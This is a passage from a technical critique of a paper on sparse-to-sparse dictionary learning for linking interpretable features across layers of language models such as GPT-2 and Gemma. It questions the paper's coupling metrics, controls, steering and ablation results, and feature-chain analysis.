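The entry $M_{ji}$ is the dot product of feature $j$'s encoder row at layer $t+1$ and feature $i$'s decoder vector at layer $t$, the same kind of product that Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. Each column contains the possible links from one earlier feature. The researchers convert the column into shares that add up to 1:

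$$p_{ji}=\frac{|M_{ji}|}{\sum_{j'}|M_{j'i}|}.$$

The Top-5 ratio is the total of the five largest shares, averaged over all earlier features. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_{ji}\ln p_{ji}\Big),$$

averaged in the same way. It equals $n$ when a feature's coupling is spread equally over $n$ later features. For example, a feature with one share of 0.5 and four of 0.125 has a Top-5 ratio of 1 and an effective rank of 4. A high ratio and a low rank mean that each feature couples with only a few later ones.

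Taking the absolute value means that a strong negative product also counts as a link, so a feature's main "successor" may be a feature it suppresses.

The researchers trained every method on eight models (three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B) with five random seeds each. The table gives the averages for GPT-2 small. The last column shows how well a linear fit on the inputs at this layer predicts the inputs to the next layer's features before the TopK rule is applied.

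| Method | Top-5 ratio | Effective rank | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, separate decoders | 0.185 | 56.3 | 0.270 |
| Autoencoder | 0.206 | 51.2 | 0.294 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.245 | 38.9 | 0.313 |
| Transcoder | 0.268 | 35.4 | 0.333 |
| End-to-end autoencoder | 0.298 | 31.2 | 0.327 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.315 | 28.4 | 0.370 |
| Crosscoder | 0.345 | 25.6 | 0.394 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.495 | 16.2 | 0.543 |

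End-to-end autoencoders learn to preserve the model's output, either in addition to its activations or instead of them. Sparse-to-sparse learning had the highest Top-5 ratio and the lowest effective rank on all eight models. Links were weakest with the shared encoder, so giving features the same index at every layer did not make them correspond.

### Problems with the comparison

Kaneko and colleagues point out that these measures partly overlap with the method's training objective. The method learns to make one layer's code predict the next, so a good score mainly shows that the training worked.

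The coupling matrix also doesn't suit the joint models. A crosscoder links feature $i$ at one layer to feature $i$ at the next by construction. The entry $M_{ii}$ can be small even though this link is exact, because the encoder may read the feature mostly from another layer, as Demou and colleagues found for many crosscoder features. A CLT is meant to represent a persistent feature once, without a copy at the next layer, so a low Top-5 ratio may mean it is working as intended.

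Ordinary autoencoders have a different disadvantage, which is that their decoder vectors describe the residual stream at their own layer, while the next encoder reads the stream one layer later. A sparse-to-sparse decoder writes directly into the stream that the next encoder reads.

The reported values are also hard to explain. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the dictionaries have 16 times as many features (12,288). Suppose a feature has one perfect successor, with a product of 1, and the other encoder rows are random directions of length 1. Their products with the decoder vector average about 0.029 in absolute value, so their absolute values sum to about 354. The five largest, including the perfect match, sum to about 1.5. The Top-5 ratio would then be less than 0.005, and the effective rank would be above 9,000. Even the ordinary autoencoder's reported ratio of 0.206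 is over 40 times higher.

Learned directions are not random, but there is a limit for any set of encoder rows that have equal length and are spread evenly over the space:

1. The squared cosine between a decoder vector and the rows averages 1/768, so the 12,288 squared cosines add up to 16.
2. No cosine is larger than 1 in absolute value, so each is at least as large as its square. The absolute values therefore add up to at least 16.
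3. The five largest add up to at most 5, so the Top-5 ratio cannot exceed $5/16\approx0.31$.

The limit depends only on the ratio of features to dimensions, so it is the same for all eight models. Sparse-to-sparse learning averaged 0.537 across them, which is above the limit, as are the crosscoder and CLT values for GPT-2 small.

Encoder rows of very different lengths could explain this. The method fixes the length of the decoder vectors but not of the encoder rows, so a few later features with very long rows would dominate every column. The ratio would then be high even if the earlier features had no particular partners. Rescaling all the rows to length 1 before computing the ratio would test this. The ratio would also rise if the researchers had set small entries to zero or used only part of the matrix, but the paper and its appendices describe no such step. Until someone explains the values,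 the ranking of the methods is easier to trust than the claim that half of a feature's coupling goes to five later features.

### Controls that use the same design

Some of the paper's controls avoid comparing different architectures. On GPT-2 large, Kaneko and colleagues started two runs from the same pretrained weights, with the same number of further updates and the same reduction to 32 features. One run predicted the next layer's code, and the other continued to predict the next layer's stream.

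| Fine-tuning target | Top-5 ratio | $R^2$ | Unexplained variance | Change in output (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next layer's stream | 0.314 | 0.374 | 13.7% | 0.068 |
| Next layer's code | 0.545 | 0.600 | 14.2% | 0.046 |

The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities move when the prediction replaces the real stream. Training on the code made reconstruction slightly worse but produced the stronger links, so the extra training pass can't explain the improvement.

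As another control, the researchers trained a full matrix that maps one code directly to the next without going through the residual stream. Averaged over the eight models, its weights were more concentrated than the main method's, with a Top-5 ratio of 0.766 compared with 0.537. But its $R^2$ was only 0.309, so it aligned the codes no better than passing the stream on unchanged, which gave 0.323. The researchers conclude that concentrated weights are not sufficient evidence of correspondence.

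Sparse-to-sparse learning also takes fairly little compute. For Gemma 2 2B, it took 12.3 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 8.2 hours for autoencoders and 34.4 for a CLT.

### Steering and removing features

Kaneko and colleagues regard steering and ablation as their main independent evidence. For steering, they computed the difference between each feature's average activation on two sets of texts, such as positive and negative film reviews, and added a multiple of these differences to the codes at every layer. They adjusted the multiple for each method so that steering changed the output probabilities by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.05 per token. This avoids the unequal steering strengths in CircuitSteer's comparison.

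Sparse-to-sparse learning steered best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every other method in 12. For sentiment on GPT-2 small, it shifted the probability of positive text by an average of 0.167, compared with 0.155 for end-to-end autoencoders, 0.149 for crosscoders and 0.146 for CLTs. The exception was sentiment on Pythia-160M, where end-to-end autoencoders did slightly better (0.158 against 0.152).

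The second task was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. The reported gain in multiple-choice accuracy on GPT-2 small was 0.347, compared with 0.203 for autoencoders. The test set has 163 questions, so a gain of 0.347 as a fraction would mean about 57 more correct answers, which is a lot for such a small change in the output. A gain of 0.347 percentage points would mean about half a question. Neither reading fits every figure. As a fraction, an average of five runs on 163 questions can change only in steps of about 0.0012, and the possible values closest to 0.203 round to 0.202 and 0.204. The scoring probably includes a step that the paper doesn't describe.

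To test ablation, the researchers removed the one, two, four or eight most active features at a layer and measured how much further the output moved from the original. The average increase in KL divergence was 0.216 for sparse-to-sparse learning and 0.185 for end-to-end autoencoders, though end-to-end autoencoders did better on Pythia-160M (0.179 against 0.168). They also preserved the output better on Pythia-410M before any features were removed.

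Activation magnitude doesn't fully explain why removing the strongest features has a large effect. On GPT-2 large, removing the most active features had 1.52 times the effect of removing other features matched in magnitude, compared with 1.37 times for end-to-end autoencoders.

Both experiments show that the features influence the model's output, but neither tests the links between features. Testing those links would require removal experiments like those on flow graphs.

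### Chains of coupled features

Kaneko and colleagues also followed features through GPT-2 large by taking the strongest entry in each column of the coupling matrix, layer after layer. They describe four kinds of chain:

| Chain | Share of coupling with the main successors |
|---|---|
| Positive evaluations such as "excellent performance", layers 14 to 17 | 0.31, 0.29, 0.27 at successive steps |
| Speech feature that splits into content and attribution | 0.22 and 0.18 |
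| Attribution features that merge into one | 0.19 and 0.21 |
| Local syntax feature that fades | Falls from 0.17 to 0.07 |

But the researchers followed only 20 chains, and each layer of GPT-2 large has 20,480 features, so the sample is too small to estimate how often features split, merge or fade. It is also unclear when a successor counts as lost. In the calculation with random directions, a perfect successor would have a share of only about 0.002, so a link with a share of 0.07 would still be exceptionally strong.

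Averaged over the 20 chains, the strongest successor's share fell from 0.28 at the first step to 0.24 at the fourth. For end-to-end autoencoders, it fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The links therefore weakened only slightly with distance, but these figures use the same disputed measure.

The researchers also compared the features' meanings, using that measure only to choose the pairs. For each method, they took 50 features from layer 17 and paired each with its strongest partner at the next layer. One language model described each feature from text on which it was active, and a different one, which was not told the method, judged whether the two descriptions in a pair referred to the same concept. It judged that they did for 72% of the sparse-to-sparse pairs, 48% of the end-to-end pairs and 2% of random sparse-to-sparse pairs.

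The random pairs show that this judge rarely labeled unrelated features as the same. Balagansky and colleagues had no such baseline when they judged their matches by descriptions. But the check covers one pair of layers in one model, and none of the paper's seven baselines matches features after training. The end-to-end partners also come from the coupling matrix, and matching by nearest decoder direction or by one-to-one assignment might have found better ones. The result therefore doesn't show whether training for correspondence links features more accurately than matching separate dictionaries.
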